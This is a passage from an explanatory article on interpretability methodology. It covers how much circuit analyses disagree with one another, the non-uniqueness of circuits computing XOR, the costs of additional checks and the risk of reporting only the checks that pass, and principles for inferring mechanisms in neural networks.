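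Mahale varied seven choices, including how to search for connections, how to switch off the others and how to measure success. Every option came from published software. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short explanation stating whether it lay mainly in early, middle or late layers and whether it was small, medium or large.

The main result is the flip rate, the share of all pairs of analyses that give different explanations. If three of four analyses agree and one differs, for example, three of the six pairs disagree and the flip rate is 50%. The table shows how far it falls when all the analyses share one choice:

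| What the analyses share | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 73.2% |
| Random sample of sentences | 73.1% |
| Method of switching off connections | 70.1% |
| Measure of success | 59.4% |
| Circuit size, with size left out of the explanation | 27.1% |

The most common explanation, a large circuit in early layers, came from 41.1% of the analyses. The second most common, a small circuit in late layers, came from 28.5% and contradicts the first. Standardising the sample of sentences made almost no difference to the disagreement, so an analyst who varied only the random seed would have missed nearly all of it.

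Circuit size accounts for much of the 73.2%, but the last row shows that it isn't the only cause. Size also affects the comparison with random circuits. With all sizes together, random circuits had a lower flip rate (67.7%) than the real ones, because large random circuits touch every part of the network and always get the same explanation. Among circuits of the same size, with size left out of the explanation, the random ones had a flip rate of 38.2%. The real circuits therefore contain information, though they are unreliable.

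These figures come from one model and one task, and more than half of the circuits came from analyses that used the same measure of success, so the exact percentages could differ elsewhere. But any two circuits got the same sentences right hardly more often than chance would predict, so they were not just different descriptions of one mechanism.

Several explanations can also pass the same test perfectly. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR can be computed as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A", which give the same answers through different intermediate steps.

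The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, few enough for the researchers to list all its circuits. They found 85 that computed XOR perfectly, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each. They then tested two candidate algorithms by looking for places in the network where changing an intermediate value had exactly the effect that the algorithm predicted. They found 159 matches, including some for each algorithm, so an intervention can support one explanation without ruling out others.

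When each hidden layer had five neurons instead of two, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number. All these networks were very small, and Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might be different in large language models. They also note that uniqueness may not matter if the aim is only to predict or control a network, though it does matter for a claim that the network uses one particular algorithm.

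The right response to a disagreement depends on its cause. Two methods may measure different things, as the loss kernel does at low and high values of γ, and then both results can be correct. If an explanation fails a comparison with a null model or a test on new inputs, researchers can reject it. If several explanations pass, researchers can look for an intervention for which those explanations predict different results. Until they find one, they should claim only what the remaining explanations have in common.

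### Costs and selective reporting

Additional checks also take computing time. Calculating the loss kernel for the ImageNet photographs took three hours on four A100 processors, and each new value of γ requires new samples. Repeating UMAP is much faster because researchers can reuse the table of correlations, so computing time is not a good reason to omit that step. It makes sense to run the quick checks first and save time-consuming interventions for claims that pass them.

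More checks also create more chances for a real pattern to fail. If each of seven independent checks passes 90% of real patterns, only 48% will pass all seven. When a pattern fails a single check, researchers should therefore find out why before deciding whether to reject it.

The opposite danger is that researchers run many checks and report only those that agree. If each check independently passes 20% of artefacts, an artefact has a 0.8% chance of passing three checks chosen in advance. If researchers run seven checks and report any three that pass, the chance is about 15%. Readers would see three successful checks in both cases. The practitioners who adjusted their settings until clusters appeared made a similar selection, even if they did not mean to mislead.

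Researchers can reduce this risk by fixing the claim, the checks and the criteria for failure before they see the results. Mahale published the analysis plan before the main experiment, drafted abstracts for both possible outcomes and kept a dated record of later changes. Exploratory work can't always follow a plan, because a plot may suggest the claim. In that case, researchers can run the checks on new data and report how many they ran and which failed.

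### Going back to an earlier step

The sequence resembles the principles that Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, propose for explaining neural networks, drawing on the history of neuroscience. Their starting point is that every conclusion depends on how researchers measured the network, which is why the sequence varies the projection and includes a null model. Five further principles apply to the explanation itself:

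| Principle | Closest step in the sequence |
|---|---|
| Treat the choice of what to study, such as a neuron, a circuit or a geometric shape, as a hypothesis | State the claim |
| Distinguish information that is present from information that the network uses | Intervene |
| Distinguish a part that affects behaviour from the particular job it does | Intervene, with a test that separates rival explanations |
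| Work out how the parts depend on one another | None |
| Look for what stays the same across conditions, and reconsider the choice of what to study | Test on new inputs, then restate the claim |

The third principle requires more than an intervention. Hu and colleagues give an example from zebra finches. Temporarily silencing one brain region disrupts their song immediately, but the song recovers after permanent damage to the same region. The temporary change also disturbs other circuits, so its effect doesn't show what the region itself does. Similarly, moving a weekday's position on the ring changes a language model's answer, but Feucht and colleagues needed transfers to show that the model adds ordinary numbers.

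The sequence has no equivalent of the fourth principle because it tests one pattern at a time. Explaining a whole calculation would require several interventions to show how each part affects the next.

Hu and colleagues present their principles as an argument and have not tested whether following them leads to better conclusions. They intend researchers to return to the principles repeatedly, not to work through them as a fixed list, and the same applies to the seven steps. In the ImageNet study, Adam and colleagues went back and corrected the links they gave to UMAP because of what they saw with the untrained network. In other cases the claim itself has to change. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that sparse autoencoders trained separately on the same model can find different individual features that span much the same subspace. A researcher who sees this can restate the claim in terms of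 the subspace and begin the checks again.
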